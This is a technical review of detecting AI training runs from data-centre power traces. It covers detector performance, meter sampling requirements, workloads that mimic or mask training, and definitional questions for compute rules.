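The tracker detected every training run whose cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, 99% of those with a drift of 0.8 Hz and 96% of those with 1.5 Hz. A simpler test, which measures the tallest peak in the spectrum of the whole trace, detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with 0.4 Hz. This test splits the trace into segments of about 51 seconds, which can separate frequencies 0.02 Hz apart. A drift of 0.1 Hz therefore spreads the cadence's power over several of these frequencies, which shrinks the peak.

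Another standard method, the Thomson F-test, needs a wave whose period stays constant for the full five minutes. It detected at most 3% of runs even without drift, because iteration lengths in the simulation vary randomly by 10%.

The tracker's advantage over the simple test depends on how much real runs drift. The slowdowns of tens of percent reported from large clusters would shift a 1 Hz run by roughly 0.1 to 0.4 Hz, a range where the simple test does badly. A drift of 1.5 Hz is larger than the cadence of most runs in the simulation and is best seen as a stress test. In a healthy run, the simple test might do nearly as well as the tracker.

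Kimpson and colleagues also calculated how well an almost ideal detector would do if it knew the average spectra of training and inference traces. It detected every run at every level of drift, so the tracker misses little that a better method could find. But this perfect score also shows that the simulated training and inference traces are completely separable, and real ones may not be. The results are therefore good evidence that the tracker can follow a drifting line, but much weaker evidence that real inference lacks such a line.

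The 1% false-alarm rate is approximate because it is based on 200 inference traces. A threshold that wrongly flags two of them as training could have a true false-alarm rate between about 0.3% and 3.6%.

### Watching for a day

A frontier training run lasts for weeks, so an inspector can combine many five-minute observations. For this, Kimpson and colleagues compare each new score with those of 5,000 simulated traces in which inference is the dominant job. If p is the share of those traces that score at least as high, the observation contributes a factor of

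e = 1 / (2√p)

The inspector multiplies these factors as they arrive and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. An ordinary inference observation with p = 0.5 gives a factor of 0.71, so the product tends to shrink during inference. An observation that ranks above all 5,000 reference traces gives a factor of about 35, and two in a row are enough to raise an alarm after ten minutes.

The test should keep the chance of a false alarm below 0.1%, however long the inspector watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a dominant training run, it raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%, which is consistent with that limit given so few alarms. Against the most effective disguise tried, the test caught 87% of training runs within a day. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result.

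The guarantee holds only if false alarms in different observations are independent. A machine that hums at a steady frequency all week would break this assumption. If it pushed every score into the top 1% of the reference traces, each observation would contribute a factor of 5, and the inspector would get a false alarm after 25 minutes.

### What the meter must be able to do

The rhythm has to survive the meter before any detector can find it. For a cadence f of 0.9 Hz, the formula for averaging over τ seconds, |sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)|, gives these fractions of the swing:

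- with 0.5 s averaging, πfτ = 1.41, and sin(1.41)/1.41 = 0.70
- with 1 s averaging, πfτ = 2.83, and sin(2.83)/2.83 = 0.11

The half-second average keeps 70% of the swing and the one-second average only 11%. The strength of a spectral line is proportional to the square of the swing, so the line keeps about 49% of its strength with the half-second average and 1.2% with the one-second average.

Averaging also weakens the noise at the line's frequency, but it weakens slower fluctuations much less, so the contrast between the line and the noise falls. With one-second averaging, noise at 0.3 Hz keeps most of its strength while a line at 0.9 Hz almost disappears.

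The averaging removes a frequency of exactly 1/τ completely. If τ is longer than about 0.6 s, this blind spot lies inside the search band, and at 1 s it is in the middle. Cadences near 0.5 Hz would still keep 64% of their swing with one-second averaging, which probably explains why some runs remained detectable in the tests:

| Readings per second | Averaging | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
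| 20 | None | 100% |
| 2 | None | Nearly 100% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |
| 20 | 0.5 s | 94% |
| 20 | 1 s | 32% |

An inspector therefore needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Two readings a second are enough only because aliasing moves cadences above 1 Hz to lower frequencies still inside the search band. Many good meters filter out frequencies too fast for their sampling rate, so at two readings a second they would lose those cadences. With such a meter, an inspector would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

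Detection also depends on the electrical equipment between the accelerators and the meter, which can weaken the power swings that training produces. When this equipment halved the swing near the training cadence, detection fell by no more than two percentage points. When it removed at least 90% of the swing around 1.0–1.2 Hz, detection fell to between 45% and 63%. The simulation does not include power smoothing strong enough to flatten the load. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that if a facility used such smoothing, an inspector could move the meter closer to the chips or add one to the energy store, which has to charge and discharge at the training cadence.

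The meter's precision matters much less than its speed. The simulated meter had random errors of about 0.5% of its average reading, but the fluctuations from inference were still about 10,000 times stronger than this noise within the search band.

Most meters on commercial buildings would fail the specification because of how they store data. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) explains that a modern billing meter measures voltage and current thousands of times a second but usually keeps only the energy used in each 15-minute interval. Some newer meters can calculate power every second, which is still too slow. Protective relays, the devices that cut off a power line after a fault, are more promising because many can report measurements up to 60 times a second, but the utility's control system usually reads them only every few seconds. Parshall concludes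 that where such relays exist, the obstacle is how utilities configure them and send the data, not a lack of sensors. A separate sealed meter would be simpler for an inspector who does not trust the operator.

### Regular loads that are not training

The tracker detects a regular schedule, and training is only one possible cause. To see how serious this problem is, Kimpson and colleagues built three classifiers that use more of the trace than the tracker does, including the shape of each cycle and how well one cycle matches the next. All three separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly. They then tried other simulated loads, again with the threshold at a 1% false-alarm rate:

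| Load | Is it training? | Flagged as training |
|---|---|---|
| Full training steps with every update discarded | No | 100% |
| Gradients calculated without an optimiser update | No | 97–100% |
| A non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle | No | 100% |
| A chip's power controller | No | 100% |
| Inference with requests in regular waves at 0.9 Hz | No | 100% |
| Training that draws half of the load behind the meter | Yes | 100% |
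| Training without a common schedule | Yes | 47–100% |

The ranges span the results of the three classifiers. Some rows reflect how the simulation was set up more than how well the classifiers work. For instance, the simulation of discarded updates is identical to the simulation of training, so no detector could have told them apart. Kimpson's current probe, which samples much faster, did not separate them either.

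Repetitive non-AI programs and regular streams of inference requests matter more in practice, because an honest operator might run them. Many scientific programs alternate between calculation and data exchange, much as training does. Inference can also be periodic when servers handle only prefill under constant demand, or when a company runs a large batch of test questions through a model.

The GPU's power controller can also produce a rhythm, which Kimpson and colleagues measured at between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz on a single A100. It appeared whenever the workload varied and disappeared when the card was idle or under constant load. The simulated version in the table has a swing equal to 30% of peak power, which is probably too large for a whole data centre, because thousands of separate controllers would not stay synchronised.

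A single accelerator is a poor test of the method. Training made the same card's power rise and fall by only a few watts around an average of 370 W, or about 0.4%, and a single card lacks the communication phase that causes most of the drop in a large run. Suppose each card's controller moves its power by 30 W and training moves it by just 1.5 W. Across 10,000 cards, the unsynchronised controller swings would add up to about 30 W × √10,000 = 3 kW, while the synchronised training swings would add up to 1.5 W × 10,000 = 15 kW. Swings are deeper in a real multi-server run, so training would stand out far more.

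A comparison in *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) supports this. In six fine-tuning traces from single servers, less than 4% of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 1 Hz. In a trace from a rack of H100 servers that took part in a larger job, the share was 30%. The rack trace is only 152 seconds long, and it comes from a published chart of relative power, so it shows the frequencies of the variation but not its size in watts.

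Gravitational-wave observatories also pick up steady tones from equipment, so their analysts keep a list of known tones and discard any signal that matches one. Kimpson and colleagues suggest making a similar list for each data centre, but the inspector would have to study the site's hardware first.

### A harder test on recordings from real sites

Nobody has published a test of the tracker on measured power from a data centre. The nearest equivalent is Parshall's study of whether grid instruments could reveal an unregistered cluster of 16 GPUs. The tests added logged power from real training jobs to real recordings of the electricity supply at the Caltech campus and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Parshall says that AI wrote the appendices reporting these results, so the results deserve some extra caution.

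All three training jobs were slower than Kimpson and colleagues assume. Each iteration took about 10 seconds in a LoRA fine-tuning run of Llama 2 70B, 13.4 seconds in a training run of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 16.1 seconds in a training run of an image generator. These cadences are between 0.06 and 0.10 Hz, well below the tracker's lower limit of 0.3 Hz. A 16-second frame would contain only one or two iterations. Some of the weaker lines at multiples of the cadence would fall inside the search band, but they would be close enough together to raise the median along with the peaks, so the tracker might still miss them.

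These were small jobs, and the Llama 2 run was slow partly because it kept some of its data in CPU memory. But large runs can be slow too. Chaudhary and colleagues use iteration lengths of one to ten seconds (0.1 to 1 Hz) for training on H100s. Any run with iterations longer than about 3.3 seconds would fall below the tracker's band. An inspector could lower the band's bottom limit, but the tracker would then need longer frames to separate the slower frequencies, and would follow quick changes in iteration rate less well.

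Parshall used a different detector, designed for slower rhythms. For each hour, it compares the strength of a whole band of frequencies with the site's usual level. The results depended heavily on how the cluster was connected. Commercial sites receive electricity through three wires. When the cluster drew from only one, the detector could compare that wire with the other two, and at most meters it found the jobs in every hour. When the cluster drew equally from all three, as a large data centre would, the Llama 2 run stood out clearly from the background in only one test. That test used the meter of a single building, and the detector found the run in 32% of hours.

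Part of the reason is that the signal was small. The power of the 16 GPUs swung by about 2.4 kW, roughly 1% of the building's load. In the simulated data centre, the dominant job accounts for most of the load, and its power drops by 30% in every iteration. Weak signals should therefore be less of a problem for an inspector metering the data centre itself.

Background noise is a more general problem. At the Berkeley site, unidentified equipment pulsed at 1.00 Hz and at about 1.17 Hz, both close to the middle of the tracker's search band. These pulses came and went, and the faster one drifted to 1.19 Hz. The tracker treats a drifting rhythm near 1 Hz as a sign of training, so it could mistake this equipment for a training run. The simulation doesn't include the rhythms of a data centre's own pumps, fans and cooling units.

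Parshall's detector learns such frequencies and excludes them, so it can miss a job that uses one of them. In one test with a 32-GPU cluster, the excluded frequencies contained 51% of the job's signal strength in the search band, but the detector still found the job through a neighbouring frequency. When it learned from more data, it excluded that frequency too and found the job in only 1% of hours.

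False alarms were also much harder to control than standard theory predicts. A textbook formula that assumes steady background noise predicted that 0.12 of 120 hours at the Berkeley site would contain a false alarm. The actual number was between 37 and 110, because the background changed from hour to hour. Thresholds based on each meter's own earlier readings worked better. They were set to give one false alarm a day and typically gave 1.2. In a few cases they gave 6 to 13 a day, because the background had changed between the week used to set the threshold and the weeks used to test it. Thresholds set from more recent readings did no better than those set from older ones.

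The tracker's 1% false-alarm rate applies only to sites that resemble the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues would set a new threshold at each site, using recordings from a time when no training was running. The inspector would need independent assurance that this was true, because if the operator was training then, the threshold would be too high and the detector would miss later training.

### The amount of computation

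A spectral line can show what kind of work is running, but a rule that permits small training runs also requires an estimate of how much. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues address this question using only total energy. The total limits the number of operations only loosely, because the energy per operation varies. On an A100, the same 16-bit matrix multiplication used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. To avoid accusing honest operators, an inspector has to allow for the higher figure, which leaves room for hidden work. Rerunning the declared work on trusted hardware reduces the worst-case amount of hidden work from 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity to 0.34, but only if the inspector also knows the chip's clock speed, and there is no practical way yet to measure that without trusting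 the operator. Otherwise the figure stays at about 1. The lowest figure, 0.059, also depends on assumptions about the type of hidden work and how much power the chip uses for things other than computing. These figures come from individual A100s, and the calculation has not yet been extended to a whole data centre, where an operator could divide the work among thousands of chips in many ways.

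## Workloads that share features of training and inference

Most training detectors assume that training iterations are regular and that the work of answering users is irregular. Several ordinary jobs in AI development don't fit this distinction. Some switch between inference and training every few minutes, and others run inference as steadily as a training job.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning after pretraining, the model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, and a program or another model scores them. The software then updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning took 17% of the GPU-hours used to develop the Olmo 3 family of open language models, not counting generating synthetic data.

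*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes a repeating cycle of four phases, in which the system generates answers, calculates how likely the model was to produce each token in them, trains on the answers, and copies the new weights to the generating program. Generation is mostly decode. The probability calculation is a forward pass over complete answers, so it should look like prefill. Some of the classifiers that Kimpson tested on measurements from a current probe misclassified prefill as training. Only the training phase has a backward pass and an optimiser update.

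Generation takes most of the time. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 NVIDIA H800s and found that generation took 66–72% of each cycle, scoring 5–13% and training 21–23%. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that generation takes 70–80%, and *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model.

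Many chips sit idle for part of the generation phase because a few answers are much longer than the rest. In tests by Gao and colleagues, three-quarters of the answers had no more than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000. GPU utilisation peaked near 80% early in the phase and fell to zero on each GPU once its answers were finished. In *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the phase.

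Power should therefore fall towards the end of generation and jump when training starts, but this is an inference from utilisation. Sharma and colleagues chart only the average power of each phase, and no labelled power trace of a reinforcement-learning run appears to be public.

### A four-minute cycle

If generation takes 200 s and the updates take 40 s, the cycle repeats at 1/240 Hz, or about 0.004 Hz. This is 1/72 of the lower limit of the band that Kimpson and colleagues search for training. The timing was similar in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which trained a model to write mathematical proofs. Generating and checking a batch took about 120 s on four GPUs, and updating the weights took 70 to 210 s, so the cycle repeated at 0.003–0.005 Hz.

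A five-minute trace would contain only one and a quarter of the 240-second cycles, too few to establish a rhythm. The cycle also produces weaker spectral lines at multiples of its frequency, some of them inside the search band. If power switches between two levels, the line at 0.3 Hz has an amplitude of at most 0.9% of the swing between those levels. Its neighbours are only 0.004 Hz away, too close for the tracker to separate using 16-second frames.

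The 40 s of updates might contain a faster rhythm, but it would probably differ from that of ordinary training. In Sharma and colleagues' set-ups, the training batch is the same size as the batch of answers, so each cycle appears to contain just one optimiser update, after a series of forward and backward passes. Even if these passes produced a clear line, it would fill only about four of the tracker's 36 frames. With a contrast of 3 in those frames and a score of 0.73 elsewhere, as in the earlier example of pure inference, the average would be 0.98, against a threshold of about 0.91. Three steps up or down in frequency along the path would be enough to bring the average below the threshold, so it could fall on either side.

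Kimpson's definition of training is also awkward to apply here. With one optimiser update per 240 s cycle, at most one of the 48 five-second windows would count as training, and even most of the gradient calculation would count as something else.

Finding the slow cycle would require a longer recording but not a faster meter. One reading a minute is enough to detect a four-minute cycle, which repeats 15 times in an hour. The period would vary, though, because each generation phase lasts until its longest answer is finished, and answer lengths change as the model learns. Many other things in a data centre also vary over a few minutes, so a slow cycle would be weak evidence on its own.

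### Generating and training on separate chips

The four-minute example assumes that the same chips take turns at both jobs. Sharma and colleagues also tested systems with separate pools, where the training chips wait for answers and the generating chips then wait for new weights. In one test, they assigned 8 H100s to generation and 32 to training. If a busy GPU draws 600 W and a waiting one 100 W, this system draws 8 kW during generation and 20 kW during training. With the pool sizes reversed, it would draw more power during generation than during training.

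Waiting chips may draw more than that. When Sharma and colleagues slowed the clocks of waiting H100s and left working ones at their usual maximum, energy per training token fell by 8–13%. Saving electricity this way would also deepen the swings in each pool's power. Slowing the training phase saved energy in many of their tests too, but it would shrink the swings in a system where that phase draws the most power.

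Asynchronous systems remove most of the waiting because the generating chips start new answers while the training chips work on earlier ones. A meter that covers both pools may therefore record no large cycle. In one version, the generating chips pause partway through their answers, load the new weights and recompute the stored results for every conversation. This burst of prefill across the whole pool might briefly raise power at each update, but Sharma and colleagues do not report power at that level of detail.

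Olmo 3 used an asynchronous system. Morrison and colleagues give the average power of each H100 at several stages:

| Stage | Average power per GPU |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 620–649 W |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 560–660 W |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 272–361 W |
| Reinforcement learning, generating chips | About 600 W (estimate) |
| Reinforcement learning, training chips | 130–220 W |

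In reinforcement learning, the chips doing the training can draw less power on average than those generating answers, so an observer who associated high power with training would mislabel both. The training chips were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for answers. In the run for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, their published energy use works out at an average of 212 W. Wang and colleagues measured 78–126 W for idle H100s with a model loaded. If the training chips idled at similar levels, they drew roughly 470–620 W while working. The low average therefore probably includes bursts of fairly ordinary training between long idle periods.

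That run used 2.5 GPU-hours of generation for every GPU-hour on the training chips. A sensor on a randomly chosen chip would therefore most likely record only inference, and a classifier using that trace would correctly label the chip's workload but miss that the job was training. A facility meter would record a large, fairly steady load from generation with smaller bursts on top. The tracker might detect a burst if it lasted long enough and its iterations fell in the right band.

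Other designs make the workloads even harder to tell apart. *CTRL* (2026) proposes generating and training at the same time on the same GPUs, so even a probe on one chip would record a mixture of the two. *ROSE* (2026) uses GPUs from a serving cluster to generate answers for reinforcement learning. A chip in that cluster could serve customers and generate answers for a training run within the same few minutes, and both tasks would be inference.

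### Batch inference, synthetic data and evaluations

According to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, batch inference, which has no users waiting, should draw close to the chip's maximum power, while interactive serving should draw less on average and vary more. In the paper's tests, however, both levelled off at about the same power under heavy load. Servers kept full by customer requests could therefore draw about as much power as servers running a batch job.

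When a batch job generates answers of similar length, its power draw can also rise and fall at a rate in the same range as training, as in the serving tests by Wang and colleagues. A classifier based on regularity in a single server's power trace could easily mistake such a job for training.

The rhythm of these turnovers should mostly disappear at a facility meter unless something synchronizes the servers. Wang and colleagues did not measure a whole cluster, but one group of four A100s in their tests drew about 400 W more at each turnover than between turnovers. If other groups behaved the same way, a thousand of them would swing by 400 kW when synchronized, but only by about 13 kW, or roughly 1% of the load, if their timing were independent. A program that started every group at the same moment could produce the larger swing for a while, until small differences in speed and answer length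 put the groups out of sync.

Synthetic data generation is batch inference whose output goes into a later training run. For Olmo 3, it took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD accelerators. Morrison and colleagues assume an average of 200 W per GPU, which gives about 970 MWh. By the same accounting, the GPUs used about 930 MWh in all the final training runs combined. Generating the data may therefore have used as much electricity as the final training runs, but this depends on the assumed 200 W, and the paper gives no power trace.

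If 10,000 of those GPUs had worked on the data without a break, the job would have taken 20 days. In a utility's 15-minute meter readings, it would have appeared as a large, flat load that started suddenly and stopped 20 days later, which is also how a pretraining run would look. A detector that looks for iterations near 1 Hz would probably have classified it correctly as inference.

Evaluations vary more. Scoring a model on multiple-choice questions may take only one forward pass per question, which is prefill. If the model must write long solutions or use software tools, the work is mostly decode, with pauses while other programs run. Evaluations also take place inside training runs. In the half-hour, 16-server fine-tuning runs in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, training stopped five times for an evaluation. A detector that labels short windows would probably label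 these stretches inference, so an inspector would have to combine windows before drawing a conclusion about the job. The labelled power datasets of Wang and colleagues and of Gargiulo and Kulp contain no large stand-alone evaluations.

### Prefill and decode on separate chips

When an operator runs prefill and decode on separate pools of accelerators, inference can show both high, steady power and low, bursty power. At the levels Wilkins and colleagues cite, an H100 would draw 560–630 W for prefill and 280–420 W for decode. A busy prefill pool would therefore draw about as much as a training job, while the decode pool would draw much less.

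These levels come from systems that run both phases on the same chips. Wang and colleagues measured a system that runs each phase on a separate pool of chips. They used a 32-billion-parameter model on H200s, with one GPU per copy of the model, and varied the number of copies for each phase. They compared total GPU power and the rate at which the system could serve requests. Their results can be used to predict how much power such a system needs, but they did not test whether a classifier would recognise either pool as inference.

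A prefill pool's power draw could also be periodic. A prompt of 8,000 tokens takes about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations on a model of that size, or roughly one second at half the H200's peak rate. If the pool processed a long queue of similar prompts one at a time, the power pattern would repeat at about 1 Hz, in the middle of the band that Kimpson and colleagues search. The periodic signal might still be faint, because the chip need not pause between prompts and real users' prompts vary in length.

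Kimpson and colleagues set their false-alarm rate with a model of inference in which prefill pulses take up less than 1% of the time. That model does not cover a prefill pool, which runs prefill all day. An inspector at a site with separate prefill and decode pools would need to measure the false-alarm rate for each pool.

### Training without a common rhythm

Developers can also train one model across several sites when the connections between them are too slow for the sites to exchange gradients in every iteration. Each site trains its own copy for many iterations, and the sites then combine their copies. If each iteration took one second and the sites combined their copies every 500 iterations, they would communicate about once every eight minutes.

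The accelerators within each site would still finish every iteration together, so a meter there should record the usual periodic signal. The exchange between sites might look like a checkpoint. However, the inspector could no longer tell the size of the run from one site's trace. Four sites training one model would look like four smaller runs, each with a cadence that drifts separately, and someone would have to link them before applying a rule based on total computing.

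If the units that train separately are small groups of chips inside one building, their power swings partly cancel, as those of many small fine-tuning jobs do, so their combined rhythm also weakens. The simulations by Kimpson and colleagues gave mixed results for this case, and the experiments on single servers and cards do not cover it.

Small fine-tuning jobs may run in a hall that otherwise serves users, for example when a customer asks a cloud company to adapt a model with LoRA on eight GPUs. Kimpson and colleagues set their tracker's threshold with a few such jobs always running, so it treats them as part of the normal background. That makes sense for a rule about large runs, but the same detector could not be used to enforce a ban on all training.

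Sensors on individual accelerators would work better if each chip ran only one kind of workload. If a chip alternates between serving and fine-tuning, its trace should contain stretches of each, and a fast probe should still pick up the optimiser update. If both run at once, serving requests could draw power during the low-power periods that make the update visible. Wang and colleagues recorded fine-tuning and serving in separate runs, so their traces cannot show how much of either signature would remain when the two overlap.

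### Does generating data count as training?

A rule that restricts "training" without defining it also leaves unclear whether these workloads are covered. Morrison and colleagues call the generation phase of reinforcement learning "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". This phase changes no weights, and the same chip could produce the same answer to the same prompt for a customer. But the model learns from the generated answers, so the training depends on this phase.

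The choice makes a large difference, and its size depends on what the rule counts. The training chips for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model processed about 18.7 billion tokens. Generation takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training about six. If the system used every token it generated for training, and ignoring the arithmetic of attention, the totals are:

| | Generation | Training | Generation's share |
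|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 25% |
| GPU-hours | 68,500 | 27,400 | 71% |
| Data-centre energy | 86 MWh | 12 MWh | 88% |

A rule based on operations could exclude generation and still count most of the arithmetic in this stage, but a rule based on chip-hours or energy would then miss most of the total. Generation would account for a larger share of operations if the developer generated many answers and discarded them before training.

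There are reasonable arguments for either definition. Counting generation as training would make it harder for a developer to avoid the limit by relabelling work as inference, and would better reflect all the compute that goes into a reasoning model. But a broad definition could cover ordinary services. A company may save its customers' conversations and decide months later to train on them, and it would be strange to reclassify the original serving as training because of that decision. A rule could avoid this by counting only data that the developer generated for training, but an inspector would then have to establish the developer's intent.

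A power meter, however fast it samples, cannot show whether generated output will be used for training, because the current does not depend on what someone later does with the output. In reinforcement learning, network traffic might show this, since new weights have to reach the generating chips after each update and a record of those transfers could link them to the chips doing the training. Synthetic data is harder to trace, because the developer can store it and use it elsewhere. Olmo 3's developers generated their synthetic data on Frontier and trained the models on a separate cluster in Texas. Even a perfect detector at Frontier would have reported inference, and an inspector would have needed the developers' records to learn that the output was training data.
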